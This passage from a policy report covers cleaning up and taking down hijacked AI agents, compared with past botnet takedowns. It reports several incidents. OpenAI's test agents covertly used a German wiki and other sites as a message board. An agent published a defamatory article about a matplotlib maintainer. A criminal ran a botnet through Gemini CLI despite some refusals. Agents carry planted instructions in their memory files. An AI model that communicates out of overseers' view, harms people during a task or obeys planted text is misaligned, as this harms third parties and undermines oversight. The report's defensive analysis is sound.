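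The advisories also covered a larger group of servers that answered a less dangerous command, but the researchers did not send out lists of these servers. Excluding servers that answered both commands, this group shrank by 18 per cent, from about 5.7 million to 4.7 million. The difference suggests that sending addresses to people who could act worked much better than publishing advice. However, owners and providers also had more reason to fix the more dangerous command, and Kührer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove what caused the fall.

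The results varied widely by provider and country. Of 96 networks with at least 1,000 vulnerable servers, about half closed more than 95 per cent of them, while nine left most of theirs open. Another 73 networks went from more than 100 vulnerable servers to none within a week, probably because the provider blocked the traffic instead of waiting for each owner to act. In the United States, 2.6 per cent of the servers remained open, compared with 35 per cent in France and 48 per cent in Taiwan. The researchers had more contacts in the United States than in Taiwan, which may explain part of the gap.

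Conficker's victims were mostly ordinary users who had to clean a computer that seemed to work. The time servers needed one small change, and the provider could often make an equivalent change for everyone on its network. Cleaning up hijacked agents is more like fixing the time servers when the agents run on a provider's servers, and more like removing Conficker when they run on people's own computers.

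### Unanswered reports about ChatGPT's crawler

Someone who complains about an agent may struggle to find the right person. Benjamin Flesch had this problem in January 2025 with the flaw that let strangers use OpenAI's link-fetching service to flood a website. His advisory in the AI Incident Database lists nine ways he tried to report it:

| Company | Route | Result by 10 January |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Form for reporting security flaws | No response |
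| OpenAI | Email address listed on its website for security reports | Notice that the mailbox was no longer in use |
| OpenAI | Messages on its GitHub projects | No response |
| OpenAI | Privacy office | Reply pointing to a help page |
| OpenAI | Customer support | Reply pointing to a help page |
| Microsoft | Security and abuse email addresses | No response |
| Microsoft | Security reporting forms | "Case closed" |
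| Microsoft | Contacts listed in the address registry | No response |
| Cloudflare | Form for reporting security flaws | Report closed and not passed on |

Flesch believed that an AI had written the replies from OpenAI's privacy and support staff and the "case closed" message from Microsoft.

A victim following the usual reporting chain would have contacted Microsoft, because the requests came from its network addresses. But Microsoft only rented out the servers, and OpenAI had to repair the service. Cloudflare, which handled incoming traffic for ChatGPT's website, had even less to do with the fault.

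This is one person's account, and Flesch discovered the flaw only that month, so the companies had ten days at most. That is a short time to repair software, but a website under attack cannot wait that long for an answer. A company that receives thousands of reports about possible flaws might reasonably need weeks to sort them, so it would need a separate, faster route for people who are being attacked.

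### DseWiki and OpenAI's agents

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began using DseWiki, a volunteer-run German-language programming wiki, as a message board. No outsider had hijacked them, and OpenAI was both their operator and their provider, so a complaint would have needed to reach only one company.

The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made more than 15,000 in roughly two months. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the dates up to July, and later press reports supply the rest:

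| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and deletes the posts |
| 16 June | Agents begin a week in which they make about 13,000 edits |
| 19 June | Agents make backup copies while the moderator deletes pages |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents return briefly |
| Late August | Outside researchers discover the activity |
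| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish it |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not disclosed the episode |

The moderator could delete pages but could not stop the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which was a useful clue, although anyone can choose such a name. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the wiki, and the researchers concluded that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down.

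OpenAI apparently did not warn the site, although Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks before the news came out. That is a stronger criticism than saying the company ignored a complaint, because it is not clear whether the moderator ever complained to OpenAI. On 9 September, Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, said that OpenAI had still not been in touch, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

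Other site owners may have known even less. One researcher counted 18 more sites that the agents had used, and the group that discovered the DseWiki activity counted 23. OpenAI did not say directly whether it was contacting the owners. The company that ran the agents was best placed to identify the sites because it could search its own records, while outsiders had to search the web for traces.

The law did not clearly require a warning either. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into any of these categories, and that the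 reports go to the authorities, not the public. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Nolan found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose the episode.

### The matplotlib agent and its anonymous operator

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article in February 2026 accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, of prejudice. The agent had proposed a code change through a GitHub account, and Shambaugh had rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in each contribution. There is no sign that an outsider had hijacked the agent.

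Shambaugh could see the agent's account and website but not who ran the agent. He publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and suggested they prove they ran it by sending him a unique code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts.

He also studied the account's public activity with a reader's help. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that period. This suggested that no person was directing each step, but it did not help him find the owner.

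The operator contacted Shambaugh in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator described the project as a social experiment, apologised, and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

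The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that none of them could see everything the agent did. A complaint to one provider might have led it only to the work its own model had done. If that provider had closed the account, the operator could have continued with another company's model.

GitHub hosted the agent's account and could have suspended it regardless of which model the agent used. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. Deleting everything at once may destroy evidence a victim needs, so an abuse team would do better to block new posts first and preserve the old ones.

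### What it takes to clean an agent

Restarting a device removes Mirai, but the prompt in the *AgentWorm* trials survived a restart because it was in the agent's own files. Shambaugh points out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that OpenClaw agents can edit SOUL.md, the file that describes their character. The SOUL.md of one agent, MJ Rathbun, included the line "These files are your memory." Switching to a new model does not help either, because it will read the same files.

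Other traces need different repairs:

| What may remain | Why a restart is not enough | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in memory or character files | The agent reads them again | Restore copies from before the hijacking |
| Scheduled tasks | They start again at set times | Delete any the operator did not approve |
| A malicious skill | It stays installed | Remove it and check what else it installed |
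| An ordinary malicious program | It runs without the agent | Clean the computer or reinstall its software |
| Stolen passwords and keys | The attacker has copies | Cancel and replace them |
| The original planted text | The agent may read it again | Delete the message or block the page |

Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun told it to set up reminders for almost everything and manage them itself, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An operator who supervises an agent this loosely may not know which scheduled tasks are legitimate.

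An operator who puts new passwords on a computer that still runs the attacker's program may lose them too. It is safer to stop the agent, cancel its old passwords and keys from another device, clean the machine and only then give the agent new ones. The operator should keep a copy of the logs and altered files, because they may show when the hijacking happened and which backup is safe to restore. A backup from before the hijacking will lack anything useful the agent has learned since.

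The logs can also show which people and other agents received messages from the hijacked agent. The recipients may need a warning, especially if the attacker's text was designed to spread. Cleaning a home computer rarely involves warning recipients, because the owner usually has no record of where the malicious traffic went.

A provider that hosts agents can remove a malicious skill from every account at once. Operators who run their own agents have to do all the cleanup themselves, and many will probably make the same kind of mistake as the people who scanned their PC to remove malware from a camera. Antivirus software may find a malicious program, but it is unlikely to recognise a harmful sentence in a memory file.

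Confirming a repair is also difficult. The internet provider in the Mirai trial could not see whether a customer had cleaned a device, and learned of a failure only if the customer appeared on Shadowserver's list again. A hijacked agent might behave normally for weeks and misbehave again when it next reads the planted text, so a lack of new complaints is weak evidence that it is clean.

### Contacts and reporting services in 2026

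The existing reporting chain still works for some hijacked agents. If an agent has installed a bot on its operator's computer, a report about the computer's IP address can reach the internet provider and then the operator. The provider does not need to know that an agent was involved, but its cleanup instructions should mention the possibility. Otherwise the operator may remove the bot but leave the agent skill that installed it.

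When a hijacked agent sends phishing from its operator's real mailbox, the abuse report goes to the mail provider. The provider will probably assume that somebody stole the password and ask the operator to change it. A new password locks the agent out only until the operator reconnects it. The phishing can then resume if the attacker's instructions are still in the agent's memory or in the mailbox.

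There appears to be no standard way to complain about a misbehaving AI agent. AI companies accept reports of security flaws and of problems with their models, but a victim of an attack needs someone to find a particular agent and stop it. The contact details in the proposed Signature Agent Card would help only if somebody answered. Flesch got no answer from a disused address on OpenAI's website. Whoever answers would also have to check complaints before acting, since an attacker could use false ones to get an innocent operator's agent suspended.

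On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. It also published six reports of such behaviour over the previous six months. Public reports are useful to researchers and the public, but they don't replace a direct message to the owner of an affected site. An agent that obeys a stranger's planted text may also count as a security problem rather than as misalignment (a system's failure to follow human intentions).

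Incident databases help people study patterns, but their records usually appear after the news has come out, and nobody uses them to tell a victim or an operator what to repair. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that reporting after a system's release can reveal risks that earlier audits missed. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submitted reports, lists the DseWiki case as Incident 1668, with a summary and a link to the researchers' evidence.

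The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shows the risks of automating this work. It has two entries for DseWiki, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The activity actually began in May 2026. A third entry, OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware*, treats the wrong-name attack that Spira and colleagues demonstrated as an incident that had already caused harm. Anyone who counted attacks from these entries would count one event twice and a laboratory demonstration as a real botnet.

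Shadowserver comes closer to what victims of hijacked agents need, because it sends its findings to people who can act on them. No such organisation led the search for other sites affected by OpenAI's agents. Volunteers and independent researchers looked for text and usernames from DseWiki on other websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that they kept finding more. Some posted their results on social media and others gave them to Reuters. Reuters tried to reach the owners of several of the more obscure sites, but none replied.

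## Coordinated takedowns of botnets and how they would apply to agents

A takedown is a joint action against something that all the infected machines in a botnet depend on, usually the channel that carries their commands. It can stop a million machines from attacking within a day, even if nobody has removed the malware from any of them. An abuse report, by contrast, identifies one infected machine, which its owner then has to repair.

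### What a takedown acts on

The program on an infected machine typically contains a domain name. It looks up the name to get a server's network address, then connects to that server for orders. Defenders can act on the server, the name or the program itself, and police can arrest the people who run the botnet.

| Target | Who can act | How the attacker can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Control servers | Hosting companies, the networks that connect them, police with a warrant | Rent new servers |
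| Domain names | The registries and registrars that record who holds each name | Use another name that the bots already know |
| The program on infected machines | Usually police, with a court's permission | Infect machines again |
| The operators | Police and prosecutors | Leave the code to others |

If police seize a server but the attacker keeps the domain name, the attacker can rent another server and point the name to it. Defenders therefore try to take down all of a botnet's infrastructure at once, although the companies whose help they need may be in several countries. After an operation against four botnets in March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice thanked 20 companies and other organisations besides the police, including cloud companies, a payment service and a maker of game consoles (*Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets*, 2026).

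### Five operations from 2008 to 2023

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the controllers of several large spam botnets. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off. Spam fell worldwide by half or more, according to most estimates. But the computers that had sent it were still infected. A few days later McColo briefly reconnected through another company, and the controllers of one botnet used the connection to move their bots to new servers. The bots of another botnet, Srizbi, could calculate reserve domain names. A security company registered these first for about two weeks, then stopped because of the cost, and Srizbi's controllers registered the next ones. Spam returned to its old level after about four months.

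Defenders used the same method on a much larger scale against Conficker, the worm whose slow cleanup Asghari and colleagues measured. Each infected machine calculated a new list of domain names every day, and the attackers needed to register only one to send commands. Once researchers worked out the calculation, they could produce the lists in advance. In February 2009, Microsoft, domain registries, security companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names first.

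The early versions of Conficker produced 250 names a day. From April, a new version produced 50,000 a day across more than a hundred top-level domains (endings such as .com), and each machine tried 500 of them. If the group missed one name, a given machine had a 1 per cent chance of trying it that day. An attacker who got one name every day for a month would therefore reach

1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 26 per cent of the machines.

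The group largely kept the attackers from using the botnet, but it had to continue blocking names for years. The new version could also pass updates directly between machines, and the attackers used this in April 2009 to install other malware on some of them.

The US government went further in April 2011 with Coreflood, a botnet that stole passwords and bank details:

1. The authorities seized five control servers and 29 domain names.
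2. A federal court allowed the government to put a substitute server in their place.
3. When an infected computer in the United States asked for orders, the substitute answered with Coreflood's own command to stop running.
4. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, asked for orders and received the same answer.

In about ten days, the number of daily contacts from US computers fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. That drop overstates the cleanup, because a stopped program also makes fewer contacts. The command stopped Coreflood but left it installed, and the FBI deleted it remotely only with the owners' written consent.

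By the 2020s, police were removing such programs without asking each owner. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that sold other criminals access to infected computers. They used its update channel to send those computers a program that deleted Emotet in April. In August 2023, the FBI redirected computers infected with Qakbot, a similar botnet, to its servers and sent them an uninstaller. It had identified about 700,000 infected computers. Removal stops an attacker from reclaiming the same machines, but not from infecting others. Emotet returned ten months after the takeover, and a new version of Qakbot appeared within four months.

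### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The operation of 19 March 2026 targeted the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices, mostly things like cameras, video recorders and routers. The botnets' operators sold access to other criminals, who used it to flood victims with traffic. US authorities seized domains and virtual servers while police in Canada and Germany acted against the operators.

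Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* measures the seizure's effect on Aisuru unusually closely, because Bitsight was receiving the commands that Aisuru's controllers sent to their bots. It recorded about 1,559 attack commands a day in the three weeks before the seizure and none on the day of the seizure. It saw no more until 15 April, when it found a new version of the program that used a different domain name. From then on it recorded an average of 521 commands a day, with several breaks of more than one day.

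The pause in commands may have been shorter than it looks, because the bots could have been receiving them at the new address before Bitsight found it. The later drop to a third is better evidence, though it is measured against three busy weeks that included a peak of 3,131 commands on 3 March. The daily figure had already fallen to 686 just before the seizure.

The controllers tried hard to recover. Bitsight saw 123 new server addresses in the week of 24 March, but later the botnet usually had only about one working server a week. A registrar in Russia had suspended the botnet's main domain around the time of the seizure. Aisuru later attacked a hosting provider in the registrar's corporate group, which may have been retaliation. Companies that help with a takedown may need protection from attack.

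Kimwolf's developers had started preparing for a seizure before it happened. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version, active since February, that looks up its control server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on a blockchain. Because the blockchain is copied across thousands of computers, no registrar can delete an entry. According to Palo Alto Networks, a security company, the developers added one function in direct response to action against their servers in December 2025. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that Lumen, a network company, had also blocked, on its own network, more than 550 control servers used by Aisuru and Kimwolf.

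When bots find their servers through a public directory that outsiders cannot edit, defenders can still look up the same entry, find the current servers and ask network operators to block them. This takes constant work, whereas a domain seizure may need only one order.

In May, police arrested a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States, according to the news site KrebsOnSecurity. His arrest may not affect the new version, because it is unclear whether the people behind the earlier versions also made it.

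### IPIDEA, NetNut and Sality

A residential proxy network sells access to home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. Devices in these homes act as relays, often without their owners' knowledge. In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest such networks. In one week that month, more than 550 of the threat groups that Google tracks had used IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

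Google and its partners took down domains through legal action and shared information about the software that enrolled the devices. Google Play Protect, Android's built-in protection, began removing apps that contained that software (Paganini, *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks*, 2026). Google said the operation cut the number of available devices by millions (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026).

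Many customers probably noticed little. Google (2026) reports that proxy operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. In July, Google, the FBI and others acted against one of those competitors, NetNut, which had at least two million devices. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026) found that 78.8 per cent of NetNut's most recent addresses appeared on other proxy networks within 14 days. A likely reason is that 46 per cent of residential proxy addresses belong to several providers' pools at once, according to IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown*. Both companies counted addresses, not devices, and a household can have more than one infected device behind its address. Still, their figures suggest that removing one seller leaves many of the relays in use.

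The Sality botnet, disrupted in an August 2026 operation, had no central server to seize. Its infected computers passed orders to one another, and each kept a list of other machines to contact. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) explains that the security company CrowdStrike put false entries into these lists until the computers lost touch with the botnet. This cut off more than 15,000 computers. Authorities also seized domains from which the machines could have fetched new software.

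Other figures for Sality are much larger. Kapko (2026) wrote in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that it had infected more than 11 million devices. According to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), Europol, the European Union's police agency, gave that number for network addresses seen over the botnet's lifetime and put its peak at up to one million machines. The 15,000 is the only figure for what the operation disconnected. The police work behind the operation began in 2017.

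| Operation | Main method | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Cut off the hosting company | Spam fell by half or more | Old level after about four months |
| Conficker, 2009 | Register domains in advance | Attackers lost most of their control | Machines stayed infected for years |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Send stop commands | Contacts from US computers fell by almost 90% | No known revival |
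| Emotet, 2021 | Seize servers, then remove the program | Botnet stopped working | Back after ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Remove the program | Attackers lost their existing network | New version within four months |
| IPIDEA, January 2026 | Take down domains and block apps | Millions fewer devices, according to Google | Proxy operators bought capacity from competitors |
| Aisuru, March 2026 | Seize servers and domains | No commands seen for almost four weeks | About a third of earlier activity |
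| Sality, August 2026 | Feed false contacts to the bots | More than 15,000 machines cut off | Operator still free |

In several of the eight operations, the attackers kept something they could rebuild from, such as infected machines, a second way to reach those machines, or a supplier of new ones. Eight operations are too few, and the botnets too different, to show which method is best.

### Botnets in late 2026

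Cloudflare's counts of very large floods show how hard it is to judge a takedown from total traffic. Cloudflare (2026) stopped 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year and 805 in the second, then counted 251 in the third. It suggested that the March operation may have caused the fall, but the timing fits poorly because the number rose sixfold in the three months right after the operation. When Bitsight published its findings, some time after early July, it was no longer seeing any attack commands from Aisuru. That would fit the third-quarter drop better, but it does not explain why the commands stopped.

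Smaller attacks kept increasing. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. Most were short and used less than one gigabit per second, which is still enough to overwhelm an ordinary website. New botnets such as Dysphoria had also appeared. The counts cover only attacks that reached Cloudflare's network, so they may partly reflect changes in its customer base.

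GreedyRat, a botnet of Android TV boxes, has more than 100,000 active devices a day, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026). Researchers and their partners took over one of its main domains on 9 November. They warned that the attackers could regain control at any time because the firmware update channel still lets them send software to the boxes.

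Three days later, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) the removal of Gootloader from more than 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and criminals had used it in ransomware attacks that cost 44 US victims about $28.8 million. Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that the same operation dismantled two other malware networks. Takedowns have become routine, and attackers keep building botnets large enough to require them.

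### What AI providers can switch off

A provider that hosts agents has more control over them than anyone had over home computers. It can suspend one agent, withdraw a single tool, or search its records for other agents that read the same planted text. It can also replace the model for all its customers at once. Microsoft came closest to having this control over home PCs because it distributes a malware removal tool through Windows updates, but the Conficker worm disabled those updates on the computers it infected.

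A filter for a known planted text could be ready the same day, though an attacker can reword the text. Suspending the agents that have already obeyed it stops the harm but also interrupts their operators' work. Training a model to resist that kind of attack takes longer and may change how it behaves in other tasks. Business customers often stay on an older version to avoid such changes, so a provider may have to force them to upgrade.

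Google used similar powers against NetNut. It disabled accounts that NetNut had used to send commands to its devices, because that use broke Google's terms of service. An AI provider can likewise act under its own contracts and on its own servers, which is much faster than getting a warrant for each operator's computer.

A provider can stop only the hijacked agents it can find. Suppose 80 per cent of an attacker's agents depend on providers that cooperate, and those providers find 90 per cent of them. They would stop

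0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent,

which leaves the attacker with 28 per cent. Aisuru kept about a third of its activity and could still attack hundreds of times a day. The agents that survived would also be disproportionately those of operators whom nobody can easily reach.

### What marketplaces can remove

ClawHub can delete a malicious skill and ban its author, and GitHub can close a false repository like those in the attack Spira and colleagues demonstrated. These steps don't remove any copies that agents already have.

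Google Play Protect automatically disables harmful apps already on people's devices. OpenClaw could similarly disable harmful skills if it regularly compared an agent's installed skills with a list of those that ClawHub had removed. Operators would need to know when OpenClaw disabled a skill, since an agent might depend on it for legitimate work.

Google's protection works only on certified Android devices. A similar check for skills would miss those that operators had copied from elsewhere, and it would not protect agents whose operators had switched it off. It would also have to act before a skill installed an ordinary bot.

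### Agents that no provider can reach

Some operators run open models on their own machines. The company that published such a model can release a safer version, but it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded or make anyone install the new one. The attacker behind BOSSAI ended up using local open models.

Hijacked agents also do not need a dedicated control server. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* showed that they can take orders in ordinary language, although they sometimes follow the orders only partly. Such orders could appear on any page an agent is allowed to read. If the page is on a popular site, defenders depend on the site's owner to delete it.

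But defenders can usually read any page that agents can, unless the site shows agents different text. They may see new orders as soon as the agents do, and the site's records may show who posted them. A commercial site also has someone who can respond to a complaint, unlike many of the hosting companies that criminals prefer.

### The control server that moved in six minutes

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro, is based on 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal. He used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. On 23 March 2026, he gave the agent a short migration guide that it had helped him write and told it to study the move to a new server. The agent started at 12:42 and had the new server running at 12:48.

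When the attacker came back from a break at 14:20, none of the infected computers had connected. The agent eventually found that some traffic was still going to the old server. The attacker switched that server off, and all the computers were back at 15:22. The move took two hours and 40 minutes, including his break.

He moved because firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block his connections, not because police had seized anything. He still controlled the old server and the route to it. If defenders had taken both, he could have set up a new server just as quickly, but the infected computers might never have found it. Aisuru's controllers quickly replaced the servers they lost, but their botnet still shrank.

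The case shows that taking down servers alone is now less effective. The attacker's server code, instructions and migration guide fitted into three text files totalling about five kilobytes. Trend Micro argued that someone with little technical skill could use these files and that criminals could easily share them. An arrest might therefore remove an operator without removing the knowledge needed to run the botnet. Trend Micro advised defenders to combine server removals with network blocking and to watch for attempts to reconnect.

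Google's model was also a possible point of control. It refused when the attacker asked for a program that would spread by itself, and when he could not get around a refusal, he moved on to something else. But the logs cover more than a month, so neither the refusals nor any monitoring by Google stopped the operation quickly. Closing his account would have forced him to open another, find a different provider or run a weaker model himself.

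### Whether defenders may send a stop message

The stop command used in the Coreflood operation was built into the malware, and the FBI knew what it would do. A hijacked agent has no such command, so to stop one from outside, a defender would have to put a message where the agent would read it, telling it to abandon the attacker's task. Without the operator's consent, that message would itself be an indirect prompt injection.

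This could be illegal even if it worked perfectly. Under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it is a crime to knowingly send information or a command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes making a program or system unavailable. The law exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no exception for companies or volunteers.

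A defender might reply that text on a public page is not a command to anyone in particular, or that stopping a hijacked agent prevents damage instead of causing it. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments in a case about an agent. They are too uncertain for a security company to rely on when it might anger thousands of operators.

Police could ask a court for permission to send the message. The Coreflood operation relied on a civil court order, and since December 2016 a single US judge has been able to authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts. But a judge would probably want to know what the message would do, and that might differ between agents. One might stop the attack, another might ignore the message, and a third might cancel its operator's legitimate work. If one agent in a thousand reacted harmfully, a message to 100,000 agents would harm about 100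 operators.

The agents' location is another difficulty. The Coreflood server sent stop commands only to addresses in the United States because the court's authority was limited. A hosted agent's address shows where the provider's servers are, but the operator may live in another country.

CrowdStrike's false entries in Sality's contact lists are a partial precedent for changing a hijacked agent's memory from outside, because they also changed data on other people's computers. But only the malicious program used those lists. An agent's memory file may contain the operator's appointments and notes alongside the attacker's instructions, so changing it could destroy valuable data.

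Developers could also train models to obey official stop messages, but attackers would imitate them, and the training would weaken the rule that an agent should not take orders from strangers. There are safer ways to stop an agent:

- **Remove the orders.** A site's owner can delete the page that contains them. This sends nothing to the agent, but it leaves any instructions that the agent has already saved.
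- **Stop the agent at the provider.** The provider refuses further requests from that agent under its contract with the operator. This cannot reach agents that run on local models.
- **Build in a pause function.** The program around the model could accept a signed order to pause, check the signature itself and never show the text to the model. Operators would agree to this when they installed the program.

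A pause function should only be able to pause the agent, and the operator should be able to restart the agent afterward. Even then, somebody who stole the signing key could halt every agent that accepted it. An attacker with full control of the computer could disable the function, so it would be most useful against attacks that work only through the agent, such as phishing from its operator's mailbox.

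### What a standing working group would need

The Conficker Working Group formed after the worm had infected millions of computers. Its members had to find the right people at more than a hundred domain registries in a few weeks. A similar group for hijacked AI agents could make these contacts before an attack.

Its members would have to include the companies that control each part of the system: model providers, developers of widely used agents, skill marketplaces, code-hosting sites and large mail providers. It would also need domain registries and network operators for cases in which agents have installed ordinary bots. The Shadowserver Foundation would be a natural member because it took part in the operations against Aisuru, Sality, NetNut and Gootloader. Developers of open models and operators who run their own agents should also have a place. Otherwise, the large providers alone would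 decide when to stop other people's work.

Each member would need a clear legal basis for its part in a takedown. Providers and marketplaces could include terms in their contracts that let them pause an agent or disable a skill under specified conditions. Police in several countries would have to prepare applications for the steps that need court approval. Competing companies would need legal advice before jointly refusing a customer, because competition law may restrict such agreements.

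The group would have to share evidence without exposing operators' private data. An agent's log may contain the planted text in the middle of somebody's medical correspondence. Often a member would need only the planted text, its location, the time and the action that followed. Members would also have to handle the text carefully, because an analyst's agent might read it and follow its instructions. They could store the text in a form that their agents cannot open, and share a hash instead when an exact match is enough.

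Waiting for everyone to be ready makes a takedown more effective, but attacks on third parties continue in the meantime. The operation against Sality took years to prepare, which would be far too slow for an agent that is sending phishing mail. A provider should pause that agent immediately and keep the records. The group could then coordinate action against the planted text, the accounts that posted it and the people responsible. It could also agree on a maximum delay, after which any member may act alone.

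Restoring agents would be a large part of the work, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when few agents are hijacked. Suppose a provider hosts ten million agents, of which 10,000 are hijacked. Its detector finds 95 per cent of the hijacked agents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

| | Number of agents | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Not hijacked | 9,990,000 | 9,990 |

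More than half of the stopped agents would be innocent. The provider should therefore pause agents without deleting their memory or scheduled tasks, tell each operator why, and give them a contact who can review the decision. The two-day target for blocklist removals would be too slow for an operator whose agent handles urgent customer mail. The provider could first let the agent read and draft messages, then restore its permission to send them once someone had checked its files. If the provider and the operator still disagreed, someone outside the company would have to decide.

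## Who bears the cost: incentives and liability

Providers pay to run detectors and review paused agents, and operators lose an agent's work during each pause, but most of the benefit goes to third parties. The same mismatch is part of why open relays and infected computers lasted as long as they did. The owner of an abused machine usually lost little, while the victims lost much more and could not reach the attacker.

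### The owner's choice

Suppose the owner of a machine could prevent its abuse for 20 a year. Without prevention, the abuse costs the owner 5, perhaps through a slower connection, and costs outsiders 200. Prevention would save 205 in total, but the owner would spend 20 to save 5, so an owner who considers only their own costs does nothing. Economists call the outsiders' 200 a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

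A penalty changes the owner's choice if its expected cost covers the missing 15. If a penalty of size *D* has probability *p*, the owner pays for prevention when

5 + *p* × *D* > 20.

| Penalty | Chance that it reaches the owner | Expected cost of doing nothing | Does the owner pay for prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | No |
| Blocklisting that costs 40 in lost mail | 50% | 25 | Yes |
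| Fine of 100 | 10% | 15 | No |
| Fine of 100 | 20% | 25 | Yes |
| Liability for the outsiders' 200 | 5% | 15 | No |
| Liability for the outsiders' 200 | 10% | 25 | Yes |

In this example, blocklisting works even though it is the smallest penalty, because it is the most likely to reach the owner. Liability is the largest penalty, but a victim has to find the owner, prove the case and decide the money is worth the trouble. If 200 people lose 1 each, probably none of them will sue.

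A penalty can also be too strong. An owner with a 50% chance of a 1,000 fine would pay up to 505 to avoid it, or unplug the machine, even though the abuse causes only 205 in harm.

### Liability for internet providers

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004), Lichtman and Posner argued that internet providers should bear some responsibility for attacks that pass through their customers' connections.

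Lichtman and Posner begin by asking when the law should make one party pay for another's wrong. The answer matters little if the wrongdoer is easy to find and able to pay, and if the parties can bargain. For example, a delivery driver with enough money and the shop that employs him will agree on who inspects the van, whichever of them the law holds liable. Neither condition holds for computer attacks. Attackers hide well, and few could pay for the damage even if police caught them. Providers could in theory agree to compensate each other, but Lichtman and Posner thought so many interdependent contracts would always be out of date.

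The two law professors chose internet providers mainly because providers have some control. A provider could compare a customer's traffic with its usual pattern, much as a bank looks for stolen cards, and then phone the customer or slow the connection. The professors admitted that they were not experts on the technology and accepted that control alone does not justify liability. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by monitoring calls, but this would do too much harm to privacy and ordinary conversation.

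Careless customers are easier to find than attackers, but each contributes so little to the damage that suing one is rarely worthwhile. A claim against their provider would cover the small harms from many customers at once.

### Fixed penalties for slow cleanup

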